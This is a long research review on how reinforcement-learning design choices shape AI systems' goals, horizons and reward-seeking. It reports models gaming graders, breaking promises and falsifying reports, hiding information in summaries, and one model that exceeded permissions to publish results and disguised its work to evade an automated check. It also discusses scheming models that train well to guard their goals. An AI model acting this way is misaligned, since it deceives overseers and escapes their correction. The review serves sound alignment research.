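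One reader of the post raised the more basic problem that many useful abilities are general. Arithmetic helps in many tasks and has nothing to do with graders, so variety should favour it too. The same reader thought the model needed to account for how hard each skill is to learn. If pleasing the grader in some task requires the local skill anyway, training may simply improve that skill.

The boundary also suggests that developers could lower the starting share instead of reducing variety. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, leans towards removing descriptions of specific training environments from what a model learns, so that it is less likely to recognise one and look for its scoring rules. Puria is more wary of removing general knowledge about graders. Current models tend to follow automated graders to the letter, perhaps mainly when they think one is present. A model that could no longer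 tell whether a grader was present might treat people's requests the same way. No experiment supports this yet, and Puria does not think it is the most likely outcome.

### The same amount of training, spread more widely

Adding tasks in the toy model also adds training, but the general habit can become just as common when the total practice per unit of time stays fixed. Suppose 50 tasks share the practice that one task would have had. Each local skill then takes 50 times as long to learn, so grader reasoning keeps its advantage for 250 units of time instead of 5. Every attempt still counts towards the general habit, so $1/p$ falls by 0.4 per unit and reaches the same point as before. Training has to last long enough, though, because the habit would still account for only 1.7% of attempts after 100 units.

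*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and the researchers tested it on several training set-ups and models. They argue that such measurements would let people compare and test explanations of why traits spread, which are still mostly qualitative.

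Like the Price equation that Soubki and colleagues used, this framework tracks how common a trait is. The Price equation takes each response's gain in probability as given, but Apollo Research wants to identify the pressures that make a trait more or less common. A developer needs to know those pressures to decide what to change. For instance, if a trait is spreading because the tasks are so varied, correcting one faulty task will do little to stop it.

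### Teaching a model what its grader wants

Testing any of this requires a way to measure reward-seeking, which is sometimes obvious. A late training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 was asked for a random odd number, but the request came with a stray block of data showing that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

But models don't always write such reasoning down, and they may recognise a stated grader preference as a test. One model noticed the conflict between users and the grader, and sided with the users because it expected graders to reward that choice.

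In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) taught models about graders' preferences through fine-tuning instead of the prompt. They trained one copy of a model on invented articles, memos and textbooks in which the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy saw about 9,200 documents, or 20 million tokens. The documents described only what graders and users preferred, never how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

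Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared how often they used comprehensions:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate when the grader prefers them} - \text{rate when users prefer them}$$

The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows users, and zero for one that ignores both.

The documents include a second party because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read only that European law favoured comprehensions. It concluded that the leadership must support the law and switched to comprehensions. If the documents mention only the grader, a model might likewise follow the grader's preference because it assumes users share it. Giving the two parties opposite preferences rules this out.

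To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. They also tried it on a version that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. That version's average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. The gap increased much less in a version of another model, Kimi K2.5, after similar training, which matched Redwood's impression that it had absorbed the cheating less.

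The main study used versions of o3 saved at different points in one long run of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, the leadership and an invented European law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the models' preference between them changed comparatively little. The later models were therefore more responsive to the grader specifically, rather than to authorities in general, although the strength of the trend varied between tests.

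The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
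| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, describes the same pattern in a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

The late version already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty made the model mostly honest. Both sets of documents made the early version more honest, probably because they mentioned honesty and promises so often. The gap between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

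These results are strong evidence that the late version's honesty depended on what it had learned about its grader. They don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which had further training. The researchers matched the two sets of documents for length, tone and variety, but they can't rule out that some other difference made one party more persuasive.

The study provides less support for the variety hypothesis than it might seem, because its models differed in how long they had trained and the researchers did not vary the mix of tasks. Reward-seeking could have grown because the tasks were varied, because the run was long, or because some of the graders rewarded cheating.

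### An attempt to repeat the result

Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026), a course project, applied the contrastive method to those versions and did not find the effect. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answers.

The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this. According to *OlmoRL / GRPO*, a set of unofficial notes, Olmo's reinforcement learning used about 100,000 prompts from four domains. OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures for o3, but if o3's training was longer or more varied, the toy model would predict more reward-seeking in o3. Olmo had also gone through supervised fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning, which may have made reasoning about the grader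 rarer when it began.

The measurement could also have worked less well on Olmo. It requires a model to have a clear concept of its grader and its developer, and Højmark and colleagues expect that concept to be clearer in more capable models. In their early experiments, models that could repeat the new information when asked often failed to use it in later tasks. After they changed the fine-tuning to make the information more prominent, it still rarely came up in some tests. A model that doesn't apply what it has read will show no gap, however strongly it has learned to please its grader.

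The o3 study was also larger than a course project could easily be. It used about 1,800 samples per test to measure each gap in its coding trend, and about 300 to measure each rate in the promise test. A small study could miss a modest increase, but probably not one from 16 points to 78.

Olmo's reinforcement learning did change how often the model noticed it might be in a test, a trait related to trying to please the grader but distinct from it. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured how often the model remarked on this possibility. Such remarks became much more common after supervised fine-tuning, dropped sharply after preference training and rose again during reinforcement learning. They roughly doubled between two releases whose only difference was about three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the same data. The mix of tasks stayed the same, so longer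 training was enough to change the trait here.

Olmo models do seem able to learn to exploit a grader. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a 7-billion-parameter version learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became misaligned on other tests. The failed replication is therefore best read as evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking. It can't refute the variety hypothesis. The toy model's prediction of which side of the boundary Olmo should be on depends on how often Olmo reasoned about its grader at the start, and nobody measured that.

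### Why variety could help and harm at once

Developers often add task variety to prevent this kind of problem. Another set of unofficial notes, *OLMo 3 Think*, lists preventing reward hacking among the reasons for mixing domains in Olmo's training. Mixing domains could lower the reward the model earned in training but led to better results on other tasks.

This is easier to reconcile with the variety hypothesis if we ask which tasks would make each habit lose reward. Always going right fails when the coin is somewhere else. Quitting a program before its tests run earns nothing on a maths problem. Varied tasks weaken both habits because each depends on a feature that some tasks lack. Pleasing the grader requires only a grader, and every training task has one. Choosing levels by regret, which worked in the grid worlds, wouldn't help either, because a model that always gets the best available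 score has zero regret by that measure, even on tasks where the grader is wrong.

Working out what the user wants and doing it is just as general a habit as pleasing the grader. If graders always reward what users want, both habits earn full reward on every task, so variety doesn't obviously favor either. Pleasing the grader earns more only on tasks where the grader makes mistakes, and a wider range of tasks may include more kinds of mistake. On this view, variety is riskiest when developers add tasks faster than they can check the grading.

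An experiment could separate these effects by varying them independently. *Physics of RL* proposes part of this experiment. Researchers would fine-tune a model to reason about its grader in a known share of attempts, train copies on different numbers of tasks, and test whether having more tasks lowers the starting share needed for the model to learn to please the grader. They could also add a misleading shortcut to the same tasks, such as a hint from the user that is usually right.

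One group of copies would train on 5 kinds of task and another on 50, with the same total number of attempts. Within each group, the hint would always be right for some copies and wrong in 10% of tasks for others. In every condition, half the copies would have an accurate grader and half would have one that made mistakes at a fixed rate. The researchers would then give every copy new tasks with wrong hints and measure its grader gap with contrastive documents.

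If variety works in both ways, wrong hints in training should reduce hint-following whether there are 5 kinds of task or 50, and going from 5 to 50 should widen the grader gap even if the share of wrong hints stays the same. If the gap widens only with the faulty grader, the grader's mistakes are the main problem, and developers could keep the variety and correct the grading. The comparison should use copies that have reached the same reward. A model learns 50 kinds of task more slowly than 5, so a difference in progress could otherwise be mistaken for a difference in goals.

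## How training sets the agent's time horizon

An agent's time horizon is how far into the future it considers consequences when choosing what to do. Two developers could use the same tasks and the same accurate grader and still produce agents with different horizons. Designers set the horizon largely through decisions they regard as technical, such as lowering the discount factor to make learning more stable or shortening episodes to save computing time.

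### The discount and the end of the episode

Suppose an agent can pay 1 now to receive 3 ten steps later. With discount $\gamma$, the offer is worth

$$3\gamma^{10} - 1$$

which is positive only if $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.896. The best policy at a discount of 0.90 accepts the offer, for a gain of 0.05. At 0.85 it declines, because accepting would lose 0.41. The reward function is the same in both cases. The longest wait for which tripling the money is worthwhile is 6 steps at a discount of 0.85, 21 steps at 0.95 and 109 steps at 0.99.

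For a language model, each token is a step, so even a discount of 0.99 would shrink a reward 1,000 tokens away to about 0.00004 of its value. The discount is usually 1, so the horizon depends mostly on the maximum length of a response.

Suppose the discount is 1, the same offer arrives at a random step, and the agent can't tell how much time is left. In an episode of $T$ steps, the money comes back in time only if at least ten steps remain, so accepting is worth $3(T-10)/T - 1$ on average. This is positive only if episodes last more than 15 steps. An agent trained on 12-step episodes does best by always declining, and it may go on declining in a setting with no time limit, where accepting would always be profitable. The agents that kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone were similarly continuing a habit learned in short episodes.

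The way a program handles time limits also affects the agent's time horizon, though a reviewer could easily mistake the code for bookkeeping. Many algorithms estimate how good a state is by adding the next reward to an estimate of everything after it. When time runs out, the program can count the future as worth nothing, or it can treat the timeout as an interruption and add its estimate of the rewards that would have followed. For an agent that can see the clock, has five steps left and uses a discount of 0.95, the offer is worth −1 under the first method and about 0.80 under the second.

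### The same rewards over a longer horizon

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) trained language models on two-step tasks and changed only whether the reward for the second step was also used to train the first. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The first step was rewarded for valid, correct tests, even if they didn't cover the whole problem, and the second for passing those tests.

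Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing step with both its own reward and the reward for the code written afterward, so the model learned to write simple tests that almost any program would pass. It earned high reward, but its code did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. When training credited each step only with its own reward, the model earned less reward and wrote better code.

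In the other task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With one-step training, it performed about as well as a model could without information about nationality.

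The researchers gradually lengthened the agent's horizon in a small grid world. The agent earns a reward of 1 for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects this. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two boxes and earn twice as much. The agent became more likely to block the camera as the horizon grew, although the rewards stayed the same.

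In all three settings the reward was already faulty, and the horizon determined whether the agent could benefit from a fault that took several steps to exploit. A short horizon doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that only recognises the expected test cases. It also removes useful foresight, which an overseer then has to supply by approving steps that look promising. As a result, the agent can't learn a good plan that the overseer doesn't recognise as good.

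The approval must not depend on outcomes. When Farquhar and colleagues scored each loan summary by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the hidden use of nationality returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) examines how far approval can depend on outcomes before the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Incentives from an outer training loop

Setting the discount factor to zero should make an agent ignore everything after its next reward. But many developers run training inside an outer loop that compares several learners and keeps the best. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this outer loop can favour behaviour that increases later rewards, even though the inner training ignores them.

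"Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift" calls an incentive hidden if a behaviour would improve performance but the learner acts as if it wouldn't. The paper focuses on a learner's incentive to change its own future inputs. For instance, a news recommender can raise its accuracy by predicting users better or by making users more predictable.

In their main test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

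| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last step | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last step | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1, so it is worthwhile only if the discount factor is above 0.5. With the discount factor set to 0, agents trained in the ordinary way almost always learned to defect, as intended.

They then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Here, it ranked learners by their reward on the last step of each interval. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 on that step, while one that always defects earns −0.5. Population-based training therefore copies the cooperator, even though each learner's own updates push it towards defection. With large populations and short intervals, the agents often ended up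 cooperating under the same rewards and discount as before.

A second test used a prediction task with the same structure. The learner had to guess two random numbers, and the best guess for both was zero if it wasn't trying to influence later numbers. Guessing above 0.5 for one of them added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error, but made the other number perfectly predictable next time. Learners trained in the ordinary way did not exploit this, while those trained with population-based training often did.

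A longer timescale is only part of the explanation, since the effect appeared even when the outer loop acted after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop also picks up a correlation between successive actions, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step. They tested this using Q-learning with a discount of zero and no outer loop, and 10 of 30 runs cooperated most of the time. This is possible because, with the rewards in the table, cooperation is followed by a higher average reward than defection if an agent repeats its last action more than three-quarters of the time. These runs needed a particular starting memory, without which the agent always learned to defect.

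The proposed remedy, context swapping, keeps many copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy at every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next, so it gains no advantage in the ranking. Swapping brought the results of both tests back close to normal, although with ten learners and the shortest interval, cooperation still occurred up to 20% of the time.

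Context swapping failed as a remedy in a simulation of news recommendation, where users grew more interested in whatever they saw and satisfied users came back more often. Population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, and population-based training increased it, but only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy. Context swapping had no noticeable effect on the drift, perhaps because the copies of the simulation became so different that a recommender suited to one no longer suited the next.

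Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the simulation with 100 random seeds. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but increased it later, because it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and accurate recommenders show people the same topics more often. Their alternative, ranking recommenders as if users' interests had developed without the recommender's influence, reduced the drift with little loss of accuracy. Removing the incentive to cause drift did not eliminate it, however, because even random recommendations caused some.

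These are toy environments, and nobody has measured how strong such incentives are in commercial systems. But a company that compares several versions of an assistant and keeps the one users return to most often is running a slow outer loop. That loop could favour effects on users that appear weeks after a training episode ends.

### Arguments about goals that outlast the episode

An agent might also come to care about consequences that no part of its training responds to. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines how this could happen. He uses argument and hypothetical examples, not measurements of trained models.

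Carlsmith defines an episode as the period over which training responds to the consequences of an action. This period need not match the episode defined in the program. In the prisoner's dilemma test, an episode in his sense would include the later rewards that the outer loop uses to rank learners. Cooperation in this test is a response to training pressure, so it is not an example of a goal that extends beyond the episode.

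A goal that extends beyond the training episode can arise by itself and happen to do well in training. A model that earns reward for collecting gold coins might learn "get gold coins over all time" instead of "get gold coins in this episode". If it never has to give up coins in one episode to get coins in a later one, the two goals earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor the shorter-term goal.

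Carlsmith thinks it plausible that a model will care about what happens after its allotted time ends, because goals don't normally come with time limits. A model with five minutes to solve a maths problem may still care about the solution after the five minutes are up. Models may also measure time differently from people. Training could teach a model to finish within 100 clicks, but this wouldn't determine how many days ahead it should care about once it works in the real world.

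The main reason to doubt that a model will learn a longer-term goal is that training never directly encourages one, and penalises the model whenever such a goal reduces its reward. If a model has five minutes to work on a maths problem and spends them writing a letter urging future mathematicians to solve it, it scores badly. Developers can also create such conflicts on purpose, by offering the model more coins later in exchange for fewer now and penalising it for accepting. Carlsmith expects this to work best before the model understands that it is in training. After that, a model with a long-term goal might refuse the offer to avoid being changed.

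Training can also produce a long-term goal because of the goal's strategic effects. For example, a model might understand its situation and want to satisfy its curiosity during the episode, which sometimes lowers its reward. If it also wanted to satisfy its curiosity in the distant future, it might decide to score well now so that training would leave its goal intact. It would then earn more reward, so training could favour the longer-term goal. Training would in effect be searching for any goal that led to this strategy, so the goal wouldn't have to arise by luck.

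Training changes a model in tiny steps, and each step has to improve the reward, but making the model's curiosity last slightly longer probably wouldn't make it strategic. Carlsmith compares the problem to turning someone who mostly wants to spend time with family into a person devoted to the far future by making small adjustments to their brain. However, people have wrongly assumed before that small improvements couldn't add up to something complex, such as the eye, so Carlsmith doesn't rule out that training could gradually make a model strategic.

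The argument for the first route seems stronger, because it requires only that two goals do equally well in training, and earlier experiments have shown agents learning unintended goals in such cases. Those experiments involved colours, shapes and locations, though, not how far into the future an agent cares about results.

### Training on ever longer tasks

Developers now deliberately lengthen the tasks they use to train language-model agents. *KLong* (2026) raises the time limit in stages for tasks that can take more than 12 hours. *Long-MDR* (2026) gradually raises a research agent's tool-use limit to 75 rounds. Both papers justify this on grounds of efficiency and better learning, since an unskilled agent wastes most of a long episode.

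A simple calculation suggests that the length limit on training episodes could also affect persistence. Suppose an agent is stuck, each further attempt has a 2% chance of success, and the reward is 1 for finishing and 0 otherwise. Stopping to report the problem earns 0. Continuing succeeds 18% of the time if ten attempts remain and 87% of the time if a hundred remain. If there is no penalty for extra attempts, the best policy never stops early, and a longer limit makes continuing much more rewarding. If the reward depends only on the final result, the same holds for attempts that involve getting around a restriction.

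Raising the limit on interactions helps real agents only up to a point. In *Elastic Horizon*, Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026) trained agents with different limits and scored any run that reached the limit as a failure. Success rose with the limit and then levelled off. They also cite earlier work in which agents that started training with a high limit reasoned redundantly and took unproductive actions. Their own method sets the limit slightly above the length of the agent's longer successful runs, and can raise or lower it.

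Dang, Just and Jia (2026) measured persistence more directly in *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*. They trained several versions of an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a stronger model working at a computer's command line. They used the same 59,407 recorded runs for every version, but cut the recordings off after a different number of tokens for each.

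| Tokens kept from each run | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from an error | Average turns in a successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,000 | 78 | 61 | – |
| About 8,000 | 97 | 72 | – |
| About 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 10.8 |
| About 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 12.7 |

Models trained on the shortest recordings tended to give up too soon, perhaps because they only saw endings from tasks that the stronger model had finished quickly. Those trained on the longest recordings took more turns without succeeding more often, which Dang and colleagues interpret as too much persistence. Longer recordings also meant more training data, so the comparison doesn't fully separate the effect of recording length from the effect of data quantity. It also used imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and it measured wasted effort rather than whether the models respected limits.

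OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the best-documented case of persistence causing trouble, involving a model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they ran into the restrictions of their test environment, but this one often kept trying, sometimes by looking for a way around the restriction. It once spent an hour finding a weakness so that it could publish results it had been told to share only within the company. Another time, it disguised part of its work to get past an automated check.

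OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the incidents into new tests. It also added a monitor that follows whole runs, because individual steps could look acceptable when the sequence did not. The company had found that its models remembered instructions less well during long runs, and training them to remember better helped the model stay within its instructions for longer. But forgetting can't explain everything, because the model stated while disguising its work that it was doing so to get past the check.

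OpenAI's account doesn't establish that training on long tasks caused this behaviour. The new model was probably also more capable than the earlier ones, and an agent that can find a way around a restriction has more reason to keep looking. No study has isolated the effect of a curriculum of increasingly long tasks on a model's persistence or goals. The closest controlled comparison, *h1* (2025), trained a 3-billion-parameter model on progressively longer chains of maths problems and compared this with three other ways of choosing the lengths, but it measured only how well the model solved problems.

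A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks with different time limits until they were equally capable. It would then give them tasks they could finish only by breaking a rule, with the option of stopping to report the obstacle. The test should include tasks far longer than any in training, because a model trained with short time limits may still persist for a long time. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025) describes an imagined future agent that works alone for weeks, although only a tiny part of its training consisted of week-long tasks. If real agents generalise this way, developers could get long-range behaviour without lengthening the training episodes.

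## Whether these choices belong to the goal specification

Developers can change an agent's horizon, and what it chooses in new situations, without editing its reward function. Whether the settings they change belong to the goal specification depends partly on what a specification is for. It can be used to judge the agent, by comparing its behaviour with what its designers asked for, or to predict what the agent will do. Some people take the specification to be the reward function, others a written document, and others the whole training process.

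### The reward function

The argument that the reward function alone specifies the goal rests on the reward hypothesis, proposed by Richard Sutton in 2004. It holds that any goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. If that is right, a designer can put the whole goal into the reward function, and the training recipe is only a means of finding the best policy.

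In one sense, reward alone can trivially specify what an agent should do. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that a designer who wants a particular action in every state can give a reward of +1 for that action and −1 for any other. But the designer would need to know the right action in every state, including the unfamiliar ones where problems arise.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when a less trivial version holds. They describe a goal as a ranking of histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and of gambles between histories. A reward function and a discount can express the ranking exactly when it meets five conditions. Four come from the standard theory of rational choice:

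- The ranking compares every pair of options.
- It never goes round in a circle.
- Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- For any option ranked between two others, some gamble on those two is exactly as good.

The fifth condition concerns time. If $u$ measures how good a history is, then putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories $A$ and $B$ must scale the difference between them by a factor that depends only on $t$:

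$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t\cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big[u(A) - u(B)\big]$$

Some sensible goals fail these conditions. Suppose a delivery robot should make as many deliveries as it can while causing at most one complaint a day on average. A fast route gives 10 deliveries and 2 complaints a day, and a slow route gives 6 deliveries and no complaints. The slow route is better because the fast one breaks the limit. If a coin toss keeps the robot idle on half of all days, the fast route averages 5 deliveries and 1 complaint, while the slow route averages 3 deliveries and no complaints. The fast route is now better because it meets the limit. Mixing both options with the same idle day has reversed their ranking, and no single reward can express that. *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023) argues more broadly that a single number handles conflicting objectives poorly.

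Even for goals that meet all five conditions, the theorem gives only limited support to the idea that the reward function alone specifies the goal, because the ranking determines the discount $\gamma$ as well as the reward. A designer who lowers the discount from 0.99 to 0.95 to make learning more stable has therefore specified a different goal by the reward hypothesis's standards.

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesise that maximising reward is enough to produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. A robot rewarded for a clean kitchen, for example, would need perception, memory and some social skill. They distinguish this hypothesis from the claim that rewards can express every goal. The paper is often cited for the view that reward is all that matters, but they define a reinforcement-learning problem by an environment, a reward signal and a way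 of adding up the rewards. Their definition of the environment includes how episodes end. The problem therefore already includes the tasks, episode length and discount from the training recipe.

The goal specification has to include the environment, because the same reward can favour opposite policies with different partners. For example, players in a repeated game might each score 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator scores 5. Over ten rounds against a partner who always cooperates, constant betrayal scores 50 and constant cooperation scores 30. Against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, constant betrayal scores only 14, while constant cooperation still scores 30.

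The remaining case is ties between policies. Bowling and colleagues discuss an example from Abel and colleagues in which a designer wants one action in a first state and a particular action in a second state that the agent will never reach. Policies that differ only in the second state produce exactly the same histories, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues conclude that such a preference is not really about outcomes, and so is not a goal in their sense. This is reasonable as long as the environment stays the same, but after training the agent may well reach the second state, and we care what it does there.

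A reward function also may not state the designer's purpose because, in practice, a different reward can achieve that purpose better. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, separated the designer's goal from the agent's reward and searched for the reward that served the goal best. In one test, the designer wanted a simulated bird to eat as many worms as possible. The worms appeared in three corridors, and the bird could not see one until it got there. When rewarded only for eating, the bird ate about one worm every 116,000 steps, compared with about one every 167 steps when it moved at random. The best reward they found weighted actions the bird had not recently taken in the same situation almost seven times as heavily as eating, and with it the bird ate a worm about every 13 steps.

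Anyone who took that reward as a statement of purpose would conclude that the bird was built to try new things. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent with unlimited memory and computation would do best with the designer's own goal as its reward, but all real agents have limits.

### The written statement

Sorg and colleagues could judge one reward better than another only because they had separately stated the goal, which was to eat worms. On this second view, such a statement is the specification, and the reward and the recipe both implement it. For a language model, the statement might be a document such as Claude's constitution.

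The main attraction of defining the goal separately from the training process is that it allows for mistakes in training. If the whole training process defined the goal, then the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin would have been doing exactly what its designers specified. Most people would say that the training went wrong, but that judgment requires a standard outside the training.

Often the only documentation is the reward function and a few comments in the code. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interpret it in light of the environment in which the designer tested it. In the paper's example, a robot has to reach a target, preferring dirt paths to grass. The designer never thought about lava, so the reward function has no meaningful value for it.

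The robot assumes that the designer was reasonably good at choosing rewards for the training environment. If $r$ is the written reward and $r^*$ the intended one, then

$$P(r \mid r^*) \propto e^{kV}$$

where $V$ is how well a robot following $r$ would do in training, as judged by $r^*$, and $k$ is how competent the robot takes the designer to be. Bayes's rule turns this into a belief about $r^*$.

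A small calculation shows how much the training environment matters. Let $k = 1$, and suppose the designer could have written only two rewards, one that ignores lava and one that makes the robot go round it. Going round loses 1 unit of utility. Crossing lava loses 3 units if lava is harmful and none if it is harmless. The robot initially assigns equal probability to the two cases, then learns that the designer wrote the reward that ignores lava.

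| Training environment | Chance of writing this reward if lava is harmful | Chance if lava is harmless | Robot's belief that lava is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lava | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Lava on the shortest route | 12% | 73% | 14% |

The reward function is the same in both rows. If the training environment included lava, the designer probably left it out of the reward function deliberately. Without lava in training, the omission is no evidence of whether the designer cares about it, so the robot should stay uncertain.

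In the experiments, the robot then chose its route by assuming the worst of the rewards it still considered plausible. In simple grids it reliably avoided lava that its reward did not penalise, whereas a robot that took the reward literally drove through it. The method had more trouble when the designer's reward relied on a program that sorted the terrain into known types. The robot then found it harder to work out which rewards, defined on its raw observations, would match the intended training behaviour, and how uncertain to be about them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid unfamiliar good things, such as a pot of gold. They recommend that the robot use its uncertainty to ask the designer questions. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) develops this into a system that proposes new environments to the designer, chosen to help narrow down what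 the designer wants.

Inverse reward design gives a good reason to record the training tasks along with the reward, because the reward is hard to interpret without them. That reason does not extend to every influence on the agent. A random seed, for example, can change what an agent does but is not evidence of what anybody wanted. Ordinary training also does not infer what the designer wanted, and the tasks affect the agent directly, regardless of the designer's intent.

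The document is weak as a specification because an agent may not follow it. *What goals will AIs have?* lists the written goals as one hypothesis about what an advanced AI would end up pursuing. Others include an unintended version of those goals, reward itself, and things that correlated with reward in training. The dispatcher model that kept endorsing its charter while choosing profit is a small example of the gap between written goals and the goals a model pursues. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* suggests measuring this gap by "inverse constitution learning", which would use a model's behaviour, explanations and internal activity to reconstruct the constitution it follows in practice. Developers could then compare this with the one they wrote.

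Documents that describe how a model should behave are now also used in training. Anthropic, for instance, had Claude rewrite training answers to fit its constitution. A company that edits such a document changes both the standard for judging the model and the data used to train it.

### The whole training process

The third view is that the effective specification is everything that determines what the agent comes to pursue. Much of the argument for this view comes from Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Turner thinks most practitioners wrongly see a reward function as a statement of how good different outcomes are. Rewarding a robot for putting away trash strengthens whatever computations led to that behavior, so Turner thinks reward is best understood as a schedule of reinforcement. He cites shaping terms as the clearest counterexample to the usual view, since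 a designer who rewards progress doesn't value the progress for its own sake.

The essay also predicts that trained agents will not mainly care about reward. The tests on o3, in which a late version's honesty depended on what its grader rewarded, count against a strong form of this prediction. Turner had cautioned that a broad curriculum might strengthen thoughts about reward, and that the essay had not analysed agents that begin as pre-trained language models. In 2023 Turner added that the essay covers only policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the environment. The conceptual point doesn't depend on the prediction, because even if an agent does pursue reward, the reward function alone didn't determine that it would.

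*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) divides the process into two parts. Selection strengthens patterns of thought that lead to well-rewarded behaviour. "Implicit priors" cover everything else that makes one pattern likelier than another, such as pre-training, or the fact that some patterns are simpler or need less reasoning. Three very different kinds of model could earn the highest reward in training:

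- one that wants reward
- one that wants something in the distant future and scores well so that developers will deploy it
- one with a patchwork of narrow habits that happen to cover all the training tasks

*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) stresses that these models could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. It also warns that the behavioral selection model leaves out the agent's own reflection, which might matter more than anything the model includes. Motivations may keep changing after release, particularly if copies of an agent can share memories and learn from one another. In that case, even the full training process would not completely specify the agent's goals.

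An obvious objection is that enough optimisation might wash out the recipe's influence. Following the post's comparison with Bayesian updating, suppose the priors favour habit A over habit B by 9 to 1, and each episode multiplies B's odds by $e^{\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ reflects how much more reward B earns. After $n$ episodes, the odds of B against A are

$$\frac{1}{9}\,e^{n\Delta}$$

With $\Delta = 0.01$, B catches up after about 220 episodes, and the priors soon matter little. With $\Delta = 0$, the odds stay at 9 to 1 however long training lasts. Optimisation therefore removes the recipe's influence only where rewards differ. When they tie, ordinary gradient training can even widen the initial lead. A wider range of tasks would break some ties, but choosing those tasks is part of the recipe.

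Some influences also survive for other reasons. According to the 2025 post, the effect of pre-training should fade with enough selection, but the post gives an example of a prior that would persist. A model that seeks reward only as a means to something else may never need its original aim during training. That unused aim could gradually disappear, leaving a model that seeks reward for its own sake.

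In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes examines the washing-out process for a hypothetical AI with a brain-like design. Continued training would fit the AI's desires ever more closely to the reward function, including its errors. Stopping early would avoid some of that, but would leave the desires dependent on the path that training had taken. An agent can also stop the process by avoiding situations where reward would change its desires. People do this when they avoid cigarettes for fear of addiction, and an AI that understands its training could do the same.

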